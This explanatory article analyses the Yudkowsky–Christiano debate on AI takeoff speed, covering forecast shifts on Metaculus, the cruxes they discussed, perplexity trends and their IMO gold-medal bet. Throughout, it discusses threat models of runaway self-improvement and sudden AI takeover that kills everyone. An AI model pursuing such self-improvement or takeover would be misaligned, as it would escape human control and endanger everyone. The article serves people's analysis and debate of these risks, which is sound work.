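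According to the commenter, a careful reader in that position would have shifted their own picture of AI towards Yudkowsky, because the log contained new and somewhat compelling arguments. But the reader would have expected a rebuttal by Yudkowsky to be more convincing than this one was. Their overall belief, which also takes account of arguments not yet heard and of what other informed people think, would therefore have shifted away from him. The commenter said that in practice people predictably move towards a thesis after reading a book that argues for it, when they ought to have a 50/50 chance of moving either way.

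That last part is slightly wrong. The rule requires the chance and size of a rise to balance the chance and size of a fall, so a rise and a fall needn't be equally likely. In the example, a likely small rise balances an unlikely large fall.

The survey is also weaker evidence of a breach than it first appears, because all 35 people read the same text. If that text contained good arguments that most of them hadn't heard, they should all have moved the same way. The rule is about what readers could have predicted in advance. Kokotajlo, who knew the arguments well, had guessed the opposite direction, and the reader who found the shift unsurprising said so after seeing the results. But if the shift was predictable because only one man was really arguing, as that reader thought, then the commenter has a point, and the respondents should have allowed for it.

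Some readers changed their views little or not at all. One anonymous respondent found the post "incredibly confusing" and could not clearly state either Yudkowsky's model or how it differed from Christiano's. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was avoiding bets and making his theory unfalsifiable, but had expected this and so hardly updated. A second anonymous respondent said the two sides agreed more on the need for action than on probabilities, and that the post should have started with their common ground.

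### The Metaculus question

Metaculus members were forecasting Christiano's doubling test long before the debate. The Metaculus question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) opened on 29 March 2018, about five weeks after he posted his essay. It uses his own wording to ask whether "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" will come before any one-year doubling. Forecasting closes at the start of 2030, and Metaculus is scheduled to settle the answer at the start of 2050.

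When Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in April 2022, the forecast was 69 percent. He reported that it "fell by about 4% after the debate" and suggested that some people had been persuaded. He didn't give dates for the fall, or say whether he meant four percentage points or 4 percent of the earlier figure.

If he meant 4 percentage points, the forecast fell from 73 to 69 percent. The odds on Christiano's side then fell from about 2.70:1 to about 2.23:1, a factor of 1.21. That is a shift of about 0.28 bit, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, so it would take between three and four debates of the same strength to halve them. If he meant 4 percent of the earlier figure, the forecast began at about 72 percent and the shift was 0.20 bit.

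That is a small effect for such a long argument, and some of it probably had other causes. The logs came out over more than three months, during which DeepMind announced Gopher, a large language model, and AlphaCode, a system that wrote competition-level computer programs. Forecasters may have been reacting to either announcement, or to the logs about alignment that MIRI published in the same series.

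The forecast's later decline gives a rough estimate of how far it might have fallen anyway. By 22 February 2025 it had dropped another 12 points, to 57 percent, or about a third of a point per month. At that rate it would have fallen about one and a half points between the first takeoff log and Alexander's post. The other two and a half points or so could be due to the debate and everything else particular to that winter. This estimate is weak because it assumes a steady decline, and there is no evidence for or against that.

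The survey and the forecast also confirm each other less strongly than two separate samples would, because some of the same people may be in both. Matthew Barnett, one of the most active commenters under the log, mentioned there that he had spent a lot of time on Metaculus. If he and others like him read the log and then changed their forecasts, both measures recorded the views of the same small community.

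It is also unclear how much the opinion of Metaculus forecasters should count here. Yudkowsky had written that the sort of person taken in by Christiano's essay was also the sort caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. One LessWrong commenter noted that Metaculus tends to agree with Christiano, and looked up how its forecasters had done on Go. Before AlphaGo became widely known, they gave about a 30 percent chance that an AI would beat a top human player in 2016. They raised this to about 90 percent after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui, the European champion. The commenter didn't think 30 percent showed much foresight, since Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had already hinted at a breakthrough. A 30 percent forecast doesn't fit Yudkowsky's description very well either. The commenter concluded that the data were too sparse to support many inferences.

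### What the forecast leaves out

The forecast is lopsided in the same way as a bet on the doubling test. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to award points, so a member who wants a good score has a reason to forecast only for the worlds with survivors, which favours Christiano.

For instance, a member might give a 50 percent chance to Christiano's gradual doubling, 40 percent to a sudden takeoff that kills everyone, and 10 percent to a sudden takeoff that people survive. If the member counts only the worlds with survivors, Christiano wins in 50 out of 60 cases, so the member enters 83 percent. After reading the logs, the member might raise the deadly takeoff to 52 percent and lower the other two in proportion, to 40 and 8. Christiano then wins in 40 out of 48 cases, which is still 83 percent. The member now gives sudden takeoff a 60 percent chance instead of 50, as Yudkowsky would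 favor, but enters the same forecast. We don't know how many members reason like this, but their forecasts would hide part of the debate's effect.

The forecast can also fall for reasons that have little to do with Yudkowsky's view of the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI could develop slowly and still fail the doubling test. The post divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI part grows much faster, it hardly affects the total until just before it takes over.

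Suppose AI accounts for 0.2 percent of world output and AI output grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by about 5 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 146 percent in the third. The first one-year doubling comes in year three, and output rises by only about a third in the four years before it. Christiano would lose on the literal test, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

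In the online discussion where participants put Christiano's probability of a soft takeoff at 70 percent, Bensinger said he thought Yudkowsky would put the chance of the four-year doubling far below 30 percent because so many things have to go right. AI must become good enough to transform the economy before the world ends, and must then not lead to superintelligence within four years. Somebody must choose to build the economically useful version, businesses must adopt it across many industries, and regulators must let them. Five conditions with an 80 percent chance each have only a 33 percent chance of all being met.

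Multiplying like this probably exaggerates the difficulty, because the conditions are linked. If AI were obviously worth trillions, companies would have strong reasons to build and deploy it, and governments would face more pressure to allow it. But the argument did matter to at least one informed person. Kokotajlo gave fast takeoff a 70 percent probability on his own intuitive definition, and said he would go to about 85 percent under the doubling test. Switching the definition moved him by about 1.3 bits, more than four times as much as the debate appears to have moved Metaculus.

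### The forecast since 2022

The forecast had fallen to 57 percent by 22 February 2025, with 221 forecasters on Metaculus, and was still 57 percent on 27 October 2025, with 222. The fall from 69 to 57 percent is about 0.75 bit. If the forecast started at 73 percent, the odds on Christiano's side have halved since then, from about 2.7 to 1 to 1.3 to 1. Measured in bits, a little over a quarter of that total fall happened in the months Alexander was writing about.

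The forecast may have stayed at 57 percent in 2025 because forecasters had settled on that number, or because few of them returned to the question. Only one person joined in eight months. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 43 to 67 percent in February and from 40 to 65 percent in April, so forecasters still disagreed widely.

Metaculus doesn't record why these numbers changed, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Shorter timelines are a plausible cause. Kokotajlo had argued that if fewer than ten years are left, everybody agrees that takeoff probably won't be gradual and spread over many years. Weaker AI would have too little time to spread through the economy. Forecasters who came to expect powerful AI sooner would then have had a reason to lower the probability they gave Christiano's scenario, even if they hadn't changed their minds about how smoothly the technology improves.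 A commenter in a later online discussion of the debate gave a reason closer to Yudkowsky's picture, saying they would be somewhat surprised to see the world economy double at all before growth became much faster, probably because humans had been taken out of the loop.

A simpler question offers some indirect support for the idea about timelines. In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, WilliamKiely (2020) asked whether this would happen before 2050. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34.4 percent in December 2024 to 43 percent in October 2025. Forecasters became more confident that growth would explode by mid-century, but the forecast about the shape of the explosion stayed at 57 percent from February to October.

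The 57 percent can't be a simple forecast of what will happen by 2050, because a gradual takeoff by then requires a four-year doubling by then, and forecasters gave that only 43 percent. The members answering the takeoff question are either looking beyond 2050 or assuming that growth will explode at some point and forecasting how. If they are assuming an explosion, multiplying the two figures gives about a one in four chance of a gradual takeoff by 2050, and somewhat less than one in five for an abrupt one that leaves an economy to measure. That leaves a more than even chance of no such growth by 2050. These numbers are rough, since 222 people answered one question and 92 the other.

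On 7 April 2022, three days after Alexander's post, somebody opened a Metaculus question on the other half of Christiano's prediction, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). In September 2025 it stood at 61 percent, with 45 forecasters. This is slightly better for Christiano than the original question, but the difference is too small to mean much with so few forecasters.

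Two further Metaculus questions concern growth after AI reaches human level. In October 2025, the 174 forecasters on *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58 percent chance that output would rise by at least 30 percent in at least one of the 15 years after that. *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) concerns how long after AGI world output would first be 25 percent higher than in any earlier year. The median answer was just under four years in January 2025 and 3.4 years by October.

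The second result doesn't match either man's view well, because Christiano expects rapid growth before any AGI that could take over and Yudkowsky expects no rapid growth at all. The January forecasters gave a one in four chance that 25 percent growth would come at least two years before AGI, which would be consistent with Christiano's view. But the typical forecaster expected AGI first and that growth a few years later.

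The 58 percent figure points to a bigger gap between the forecasters and both debaters. It leaves a 42 percent chance that human-level AI will arrive and output will not grow by 30 percent in any of the next 15 years. Some of that 42 percent may cover outcomes in which people have lost control or died, if forecasters counted those as a "no". The rest is the chance that human-level AI matters much less to the economy than either Yudkowsky or Christiano believes.

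## Did the debate find the root of the disagreement?

The debate only partly found the root of the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent most of their time looking for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute, and they found five candidates. They disagreed about whether weaker versions of a technology have proportionate effects, whether regulation will keep AI's effects out of the economy, whether anyone could tell when AI had made AI research twice as fast, whether self-improvement behaves like a chain reaction, and whether present systems lack a "core" of general intelligence. Their positions on weaker versions and regulation became much clearer. The question about a core is probably closest to the root, but neither man found a way to test it.

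### Weaker versions and what they can do

On the first evening, Yudkowsky suggested that, on Christiano's view, there could be no world-ending prototype unless an earlier prototype with 90 percent of the technology had already earned a trillion dollars. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about what share of the technology an earlier system would have. He claimed that earlier systems will be able to do practically the same thing as the final one, only more slowly or less well.

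This answers one of Yudkowsky's arguments but not the others. Christiano can accept that an AI with nineteen of the twenty necessary ideas may be useless, as long as some other system is already nearly as capable as the AI with all twenty. Yudkowsky's examples of Bitcoin and the chimpanzees still count against Christiano.

A few minutes earlier, Yudkowsky had compared the decisive AI to a system that only starts working once its builders learn a trick such as batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network so that it trains reliably. Christiano had answered that this happens all the time to individual projects but not to the leading ones, whose developers have already found the easy improvements.

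A few days later, Yudkowsky suggested a better way to describe the difference, and Christiano agreed that one question was whether AGI is more like an innovation or more like a performance measure for a whole industry. Christiano thought innovations rarely have big effects straight away, because they start small and become industries as they grow. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, had to get much better before it mattered. He expected AI to develop like computers, rockets, trains or solar panels, and said Yudkowsky was in effect predicting another nuclear weapon. He added that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions.

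Christiano also asked whether Yudkowsky thought that big jumps are common, with slow adoption hiding their effects, or that AGI will be unusually jumpy. If jumps are common, Yudkowsky should be able to predict some before AGI arrives. If AGI is unusual, AlphaGo and the Wright brothers are weaker evidence about it. Yudkowsky had said minutes earlier that he expected AGI to be different from coal, nuclear weapons and viral biology, which suggests he thought AGI was unusual, but his list of historical examples suggests he thought jumps were common. He replied only to a remark about speed, saying that GPT-3 might be able to type faster than a human.

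They also disagreed about how far ahead investors look. On 20 September, markets were falling over trouble at Evergrande, a Chinese firm that Yudkowsky had read about weeks before. To him, saying that foresighted firms will invest early in weaker AI was much like saying that foresighted traders will sell early, so that prices decline smoothly. The next day, Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen 1.5 percent since Friday, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. Christiano said they drew very different lessons from market movements.

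Christiano later wrote that he found a fast takeoff more plausible if it came from "various frictions". The question then became mostly how close people already are to doing the best they can, and where each man expects civilisation to be competent. This is more useful than the original question about precursors, because a weaker precursor may be possible and still not exist if nobody with money sees a reason to build it.

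### Regulation

Yudkowsky's view that regulators would stop AI from raising output made a crux harder to find. Christiano had been using how much money an AI system made as a general measure of its importance. If an AI that could end the world might earn very little first, he could no longer use income to test whether such systems appear suddenly. He said this removed many of the easily specified differences between their predictions.

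A LessWrong reader asked what Yudkowsky would expect if there were no regulatory bottlenecks, to find out whether that part of the debate was "actually a crux of anything". Yudkowsky had largely answered this in the second chat. He found it very plausible that output would double before AGI hit hard in a world with open borders and no restrictions on housing or medical supply, though maybe not within four years. He thought people in that world would already be building cities for driverless cars that handle 99 percent of situations, with fences to keep other cars out.

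So regulation is a crux, or close to one, for Christiano's doubling test, but not for the danger. In his commentary, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that persuades voters to accept open borders and new housing, which doubles world output over four years. Somebody then builds AGI and everyone dies anyway. Another reader objected that this confuses the speed of takeoff with human extinction, when Christiano's essay was only about speed. The objection is fair, but it also shows why the two men had trouble keeping to the subject. Yudkowsky said that caring about world output felt alien to him, and he suspected that the talk about it hid some more important crux.

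Yudkowsky's view does imply one prediction about the period before AGI: jumps in income should appear where regulators are weakest. He said that if he bet on such a jump, he would choose coding assistants or "anime waifus", meaning chatbots that act as romantic companions. In the comments he guessed that companions would become a billion-dollar business before driverless cars could drive anywhere. But that guess is about which product comes first, and companions could reach that size through perfectly smooth growth.

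### Twice as fast

Christiano's landmark was the point at which people and AI together make AI progress twice as fast as people would alone. Yudkowsky asked whether an old-fashioned algorithm that helped lay out a Google chip would count if the chip let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would count only if it doubled the speed of the whole field. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant overall output, given whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, and that he would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper permanently prevented the doubling.

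His answer was clear, and he risked being wrong. If AI makes four-fifths of research work ten times faster and the rest no faster, the field moves about 3.6 times as fast. If AI can speed up only half of the work, the field will always move less than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes.

The two men never agreed on what to measure. Christiano proposed tracking how much computing power a given task takes, or how good the results are for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. He felt that AI had progressed faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but joked that if a sceptic asked what had been faster, he would have to say he didn't know.

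Yudkowsky and Christiano tried numbers only for Go. Christiano used Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind rated its best system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in about five, which put the system 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano lowered this to about ten to allow for better hardware and the way DeepMind had tested the system. His estimate that morning had been about five or six.

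Christiano had first expressed the gap in "stones", a unit from Go handicaps, and Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014 and that a stone was just a fixed number of Elo points. Yudkowsky accepted the explanation of the unit. This exchange went better than most because Go has an established scale, which AI research lacks. Christiano suggested on the first evening that the hard part might be combining many tasks into a measure that Yudkowsky cared about, and Yudkowsky more or less agreed. They did not pursue the point, so Yudkowsky remained puzzled by the phrase "twice as fast", which Christiano still took to describe an observable event.

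### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, whose reaction dies away at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001, shows that a tiny difference in a feedback loop can produce a huge difference in outcome. Christiano didn't dispute the arithmetic. But takeoff depends on how an AI would cross the threshold and how long that would take.

One LessWrong reader noticed a flaw in the comparison between a nuclear pile and a self-improving AI. The fissile material in a pile sets the multiplication factor, and the growing number of neutrons doesn't change it. A self-improving AI's ability also grows, but that ability presumably does affect the factor. The factor would then rise as the AI improved, and human researchers would be raising it all along.

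A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose people make one unit of progress in AI, the AI then contributes *k* more units, each of those leads to another *k*, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − *k*) for any *k* below 1. At *k* = 0.1, AI adds about 11 percent to what people achieve alone. At 0.5 the total is twice what people achieve alone, at 0.9 it is ten times as much, and at 1 it has no limit.

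In this model, the field reaches Christiano's landmark at *k* = 0.5, halfway to the threshold. If *k* climbs over several years, everybody in the field will see research speeding up well before the explosion, and Christiano is right. For Yudkowsky to be right, *k* must jump from a low value past 1 in a single step, or climb so quickly that the earlier effects have no time to show. The second possibility deserves to be taken seriously because the effects build up slowly. At *k* = 0.9, it takes 22 rounds of improvement to reach 90 percent of the tenfold gain, which is almost two years if a round takes a month. If an AI went from 0.5 to 1 within a month, the rise would hardly show up in anybody's statistics.

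Yudkowsky expected this climb, from mediocre to great self-improvement, to take a month or less, judging by how little evolutionary time humans needed to get from improving their own thinking to building AI. Christiano thought AI might double the pace of research again after six months and then after three, because it would overtake people when it was about as fast as they were. They never worked out a model that could decide between the two estimates. In the second chat Christiano asked why an AI civilisation working alone would make almost no progress and then suddenly make a great deal. Yudkowsky compared this to asking him to predict the effect on global warming at the *Homo erectus* stage. He thought we know that things take off at some level, as they did for humans. Christiano later wrote that he could grant that some models lead quickly from "much slower than humans" to "much faster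 than humans", but he had wanted to hear Yudkowsky's. He thought it might have been good to offer some quantitative models himself, though he hadn't had much luck with that.

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, preferred to drop the chain reaction and guess at the assumptions behind it. He supposed that Yudkowsky expects a human-level AI to become twice as intelligent within a day or so, through more hardware and ordinary human progress in algorithms. He also supposed that a modest advantage in intelligence is worth an enormous amount. If only people of average intelligence had ever done mathematics, he wrote, Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians, might advance it by centuries in a very short time. These assumptions are better to argue about than the pile, because somebody could look for evidence about them. But they are reasons to think *k* would be high once AI reached human level,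 and are little help in predicting how quickly it would get there. The debate didn't define this crux any more precisely than Yudkowsky's commentary had.

### A missing core

Late on the first evening, Yudkowsky described the decisive AI as perhaps the first to have "the real core of generality", an underlying ability that would carry over to almost any subject. Christiano didn't believe in such a core and said he would love to bet on it. He asked whether graphs of models' errors against their size would look different once developers reached it.

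Yudkowsky asked whether the arrival of transformers had made such graphs jump. Christiano thought they had not jumped much, partly because people began testing models on the tasks where transformers help most only after transformers existed. Yudkowsky then said his view allowed for the decisive technology to start without any big jump on existing tasks but scale much faster on some less popular ones. It could then arrive without a jump in any graph people were tracking at the time.

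The clearest statement of the disagreement came after the debate. Christiano wrote that he didn't feel GPT-3 was missing a core, and that he expected such systems to "gracefully glide up" to a human-level intelligence capable of runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky suspected that their underlying models differed greatly on this point, and asked what Christiano thought developers could and could not achieve in the next five years just by making the networks bigger. One reader compared Yudkowsky's picture of AGI to an engine that doesn't move at all if an important part is missing.

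A disagreement over whether weaker systems lack some core part would explain most of the other disagreements. If they do, their effects needn't be proportionate, and the factor *k* could jump when somebody supplies the part. If they don't, Christiano's expectations about precursors and gradual acceleration are much more natural. But a missing core is very hard to test for, because people can always say that it hasn't arrived yet and that the next improvement will supply it.

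### Perplexity

Commenters on the first log started the best argument about this. Yudkowsky had listed transformers among his examples of sudden progress, and Matthew Barnett replied that their effect was hard to see in data from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text used to test language models.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. It is 1 divided by the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the words that actually came next, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, GPT-2 scored 35.8 and GPT-3 scored 20.5, so the typical probability of the right word rose from about 2.8 to 4.9 percent.

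Barnett found that perplexity had fallen roughly smoothly since at least 2014, including when transformers appeared. He called GPT-3 a discontinuity but "not a very shocking one", because ordinary progress would have reached the same score a year or two later. He thought people were so impressed mainly because OpenAI was good at marketing, a word he soon withdrew.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity. He dismissed the marketing theory because OpenAI had simply put a paper online, without even a tweet. He cared about the model's new abilities, which the scores had not predicted. In *scaling hypothesis*, he notes that it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve the analogies in American college admission tests after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next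 word.

Gwern's main objection was that nobody could have worked out from a score which abilities came with it. He argued that a model at 0.80 bits per character was useful, while one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.95 a laughable toy. Bits per character is another way of expressing perplexity. At roughly five and a half characters a word, GPT-3's score converts to about 0.8 and GPT-2's to about 0.94, so he seems to have had those two models in mind. Alexander's post mistakes figures like these for perplexities and asks when an AI will reach 0.62, which is impossible because perplexity never falls below 1. The mistake doesn't affect his explanation that you might extrapolate the score to a particular year and still have no idea when an AI could invent a superweapon.

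Gwern allowed that perplexity could show when a model had reached human level, but only once it was too late for the information to be useful. It is doubtful that perplexity could show even this, because a commenter who searched for an estimate of human performance on the Penn Treebank couldn't find one, and another noted that a machine could beat people at guessing words through memory alone.

Barnett conceded that he couldn't point to anyone who had predicted in 2018 what GPT-2 and GPT-3 would be able to do, but said this was a far more specific question than whether language models would reach GPT-3's score. He also found it a bit suspicious that the thing that supposedly jumped was so hard to measure, while everything people could measure had improved smoothly.

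Edouard Harris, another commenter, had a good answer to that. GPT-3 was suddenly much better at arithmetic, which is easy to measure. Harris suggested that this ability improves continuously as models grow, but that developers enlarge their models in big steps. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2. If skill at arithmetic develops over, say, a fiftyfold increase in size, a single step that large can skip most of the gradual improvement that ten smaller steps would show. Christiano had similarly said in the chat that usefulness would rise smoothly except for steps that depend on when companies release things. So both sides could agree on what had happened and still disagree on whether a future step might be large enough to be fatal.

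Another reader argued that jumps in single abilities should largely cancel out, because useful work takes many skills. When AI suddenly masters one, another becomes the bottleneck, so overall usefulness still rises fairly smoothly. This is probably the best defence of Christiano's position in the thread. It assumes that the skills are separate and arrive at different times, so it fails if one underlying ability improves all of them together, which is what Yudkowsky means by a core.

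Yudkowsky joined the thread on Gwern's side. He asked what it means to be a gradualist about the important questions when nobody knows how they relate to the smooth trends. He called the argument a "shell game" in which somebody points to a smooth trend underneath jumps in surface abilities, then expects people to conclude that the surface effects of AGI will be smooth too. He granted that somebody could use the trends to predict the jumps after watching the same thing happen on a few other planets.

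Christiano said this seemed "totally bogus". He had never asked anyone to care about perplexity, and he was willing to predict the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its performance on any benchmark in use. If Yudkowsky thought none of these mattered, he could propose something else. If he couldn't, Christiano was sceptical.

Yudkowsky answered that people want to know when humans will land on the moon, and that they can't work this out from the trend in brain size over the last million years. He admitted that the milestones he cared about were often hard to define even afterwards. He could say that GPT-3 was the first model to be useful without retraining, but a statement like that is no good for a bet, and thinking of the right milestone in advance is much harder. Barnett pressed him to name one jump that Christiano wouldn't expect. Yudkowsky said he was slightly hopeful about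 a neighbouring thread on theorem-proving, which led to his bet with Christiano on the Math Olympiad.

Gwern and Yudkowsky established that you can't tell from a smooth score when a particular ability will appear, and Barnett's graph could not settle the larger question. But Christiano's challenge also stands, because his claim was about money, jobs and usefulness, and Yudkowsky gave no example of a jump in any of those. The thread showed more clearly than the chats what kind of evidence would count.

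### The same forecast until the end

Yudkowsky and Christiano both forecast the near future by extending existing trends, so steady growth is the most likely outcome over the next few years on either view. Their forecasts diverge clearly only once the growth Christiano expects steepens or the catastrophe Yudkowsky expects arrives. Alexander says the two worlds "look the same until you are dead".

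Yudkowsky and Christiano gave similar answers about what was most likely, but Yudkowsky left more room for surprises. Christiano argued that this kind of difference should show up in a record of forecasts. He suggested that Yudkowsky might give some startling development a 20 percent chance where he himself would give it 5 percent. If nothing startling happened on five such questions, the odds would move towards Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. If one of the five developments did happen, the odds would move towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. Neither result would be decisive, but the two men would learn a lot from a few dozen questions.

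In practice, Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to write even one question. They tried Codex, a code-writing model. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against a specific forecast by Christiano. Christiano wanted to bet on whether the value of Codex would pass some level, because only a big jump would surprise him. Yudkowsky worried that competition might keep income from coding assistants low even if they became extremely valuable to users.

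Christiano and Yudkowsky sometimes understood the same words differently. When Christiano said that things would "get crazy" before the end, he meant companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Yudkowsky had been picturing many people looking around nervously and privately wondering whether he was right. Yudkowsky also complained that many kinds of events could fulfil the premises of Christiano's prediction without leading to its conclusion, while Christiano complained that he couldn't tell what Yudkowsky's model ruled out before the last day.

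Christiano's complaint is the more damaging. He said he constantly saw apparent evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as a machine-learning paper with a surprisingly large effect or a lab failing to invest in bigger models, but saw more evidence on the other side. Without predictions made in advance, he had no way to check that he was weighing the evidence fairly. He accepted that the two of them might turn out to agree about the next five years, but said that if so, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim afterwards that the world had turned out the way he'd said.

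### How much the debate clarified

Several readers came away with a better idea of how Yudkowsky sees the world, and one on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended the comment exchange between the two men as crisp and comparatively readable. Most of that understanding came from Yudkowsky's commentary and from written comments, where each man could finish a thought.

The live chats were less successful. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he thought in a different language, and had written that he couldn't state the view in one section of the essay in a way its author would recognise. Christiano said in the comments that he felt he mostly knew Yudkowsky's position by then, and that working through the arguments was "incredibly slow going". They talked past each other much of the time despite trying not to, though Yudkowsky's attempts to restate Christiano's view led directly to the clarification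 about what counts as a precursor.

If the debate had found the root of the disagreement, a reader with definite expectations about AI should have been able to tell which man they agreed with. One commenter with unusually definite expectations was unsure. He expected at least two cases in 2022, and at least a hundred by 2030, in which making a model a hundred times bigger would produce a disproportionate gain in ability. He thought runaway self-improvement would be one particularly large case that set off others, and gave perhaps a one in three chance that everything after it would happen within a few days. He guessed that his view was closer to Christiano's, but thought a one-day takeoff might fit Yudkowsky's.

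## What did the Math Olympiad bet test, and who won it?

Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both men had thought this unlikely, with Yudkowsky giving it a 16 percent chance and Christiano 8 percent. Under the scoring that Christiano proposed, the result is worth one bit of epistemic credit, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. When Christiano announced the bet, he said that losing would make him think a hard takeoff more likely, though he would learn little about several of the questions behind the dispute. He had also predicted, more confidently, that no AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did.

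### How the search ended at the Olympiad

The bet came out of the comment thread on theorem-proving. Yudkowsky had by then named several developments he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended, somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year.

Christiano accepted only the first of these as his own view. He didn't expect many programmers ever to have salaries of $10 million, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He was happy to bet on growth, and gave a 25 percent chance that, before 2045, automation would make the economy grow by more than 10 percent a year for four years in a row. Four years at exactly 10 percent compound to 46 percent, so this was an easier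 target than his doubling test. Yudkowsky would win once four such years were clearly no longer possible, for example if output grew 50 percent in one year after growing less than 10 percent the year before.

Christiano found the terms he had proposed unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano too could make a surprising prediction. Christiano reported that they had found no clean disagreement of that kind which would resolve "before the end of days".

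The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. The organisers set new medal thresholds every year, and roughly one contestant in ten wins gold. In some years, four complete solutions are enough for gold.

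According to a commenter, Christiano competed at the IMO in 2008. His first reaction was that AI was "significantly more than 5 years away" from a gold medal, but he raised his estimate within the week after looking up recent problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky spent less time on his estimate and gave a probability of at least 16 percent.

### The terms

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022, shortly after OpenAI reported that it could solve some formal mathematics problems. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. The conditions, including the time limit, came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build such an AI. Yudkowsky objected to its rule that developers must publish the AI's code before the first day. He thought this was a foolish obstacle that could make the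 answer "no" even if the ability existed, so he applied his 16 percent probability to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

That wording later caused trouble, because an AI might reach the required level in autumn 2025, after the last contest. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to revise his number over the following weeks. He argued that Yudkowsky would probably want more than a factor of two in credit if he won, and so should commit to a higher figure in advance. After posting this and emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16 percent.

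Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. He would have preferred to choose that problem after seeing the exam but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases problem 3 would count instead.

The procedure exists because some problems are hard for people and easy for machines. A program can turn most geometry problems into systems of equations and solve them mechanically, while combinatorics problems often need an idea that standard methods don't provide. Christiano was mainly confident that the most unusual, one-off problems would be very hard for machines. Among human contestants, solving those problems correlates with winning gold, but he expected the correlation to be much weaker for AI.

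Commenters doubted that his procedure would find such problems. One pointed out that a computer with the right tool can prove problem 3 of the 2005 contest, an inequality, in one line. Christiano agreed and estimated a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that a similar inequality would be the hardest problem, or about 10 percent over four contests. He gave a serious effort a 50 percent chance of solving such a problem, which makes the combined chance 5 percent. That was already more than the 4 percent he had published for success by any route, but he left his published estimate unchanged because he had promised not to revise it.

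The commenters disagreed about whether an AI was likelier to win gold or to solve the hardest problem. One would have bet on the hardest problem. Another, who had served on the jury of a competition considered harder than the IMO, thought gold was far easier. He wrote that the five easiest problems in 2015 were two geometry problems open to brute-force methods and three others of fairly tractable types, so a specialised program could have scored 35 points that year without being anywhere near able to solve problem 6.

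Christiano largely agreed with the juror about the gap. He later estimated that an AI able to do geometry, the easiest problems and a few standard types of algebra and number theory would win gold in 10 to 20 percent of years. If the years are independent, an AI with those skills that entered all four contests would have had a 34 to 59 percent chance of winning at least one gold medal. His 8 percent therefore mostly reflected a belief that nobody would build such an AI in time, or that it would be ready only for the last contest or two.

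### What a win was worth

The scoring compares the probabilities that the two men gave to whatever happened. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

and if it didn't, Christiano would earn

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit, or about an eighth.

An observer who trusted both men equally beforehand would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 after a gold medal, or Christiano by about 1.1 to 1 without one. The shifts are uneven because a forecaster who gives an unlikely event twice the probability his opponent does gains a lot of credit if it happens, while the opponent gains little if it doesn't.

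Each man expected a small gain by his own probabilities. Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, about 0.04 bit, and Yudkowsky's was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, about 0.05 bit. Either would have needed twenty or more such bets to expect to be a full bit ahead. Christiano wrote that such updates are slow and that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

The result would have meant more if Yudkowsky had accepted the invitation to raise his probability. At one in three, he would have gained about 2.1 bits if an AI won gold and lost nearly half a bit otherwise.

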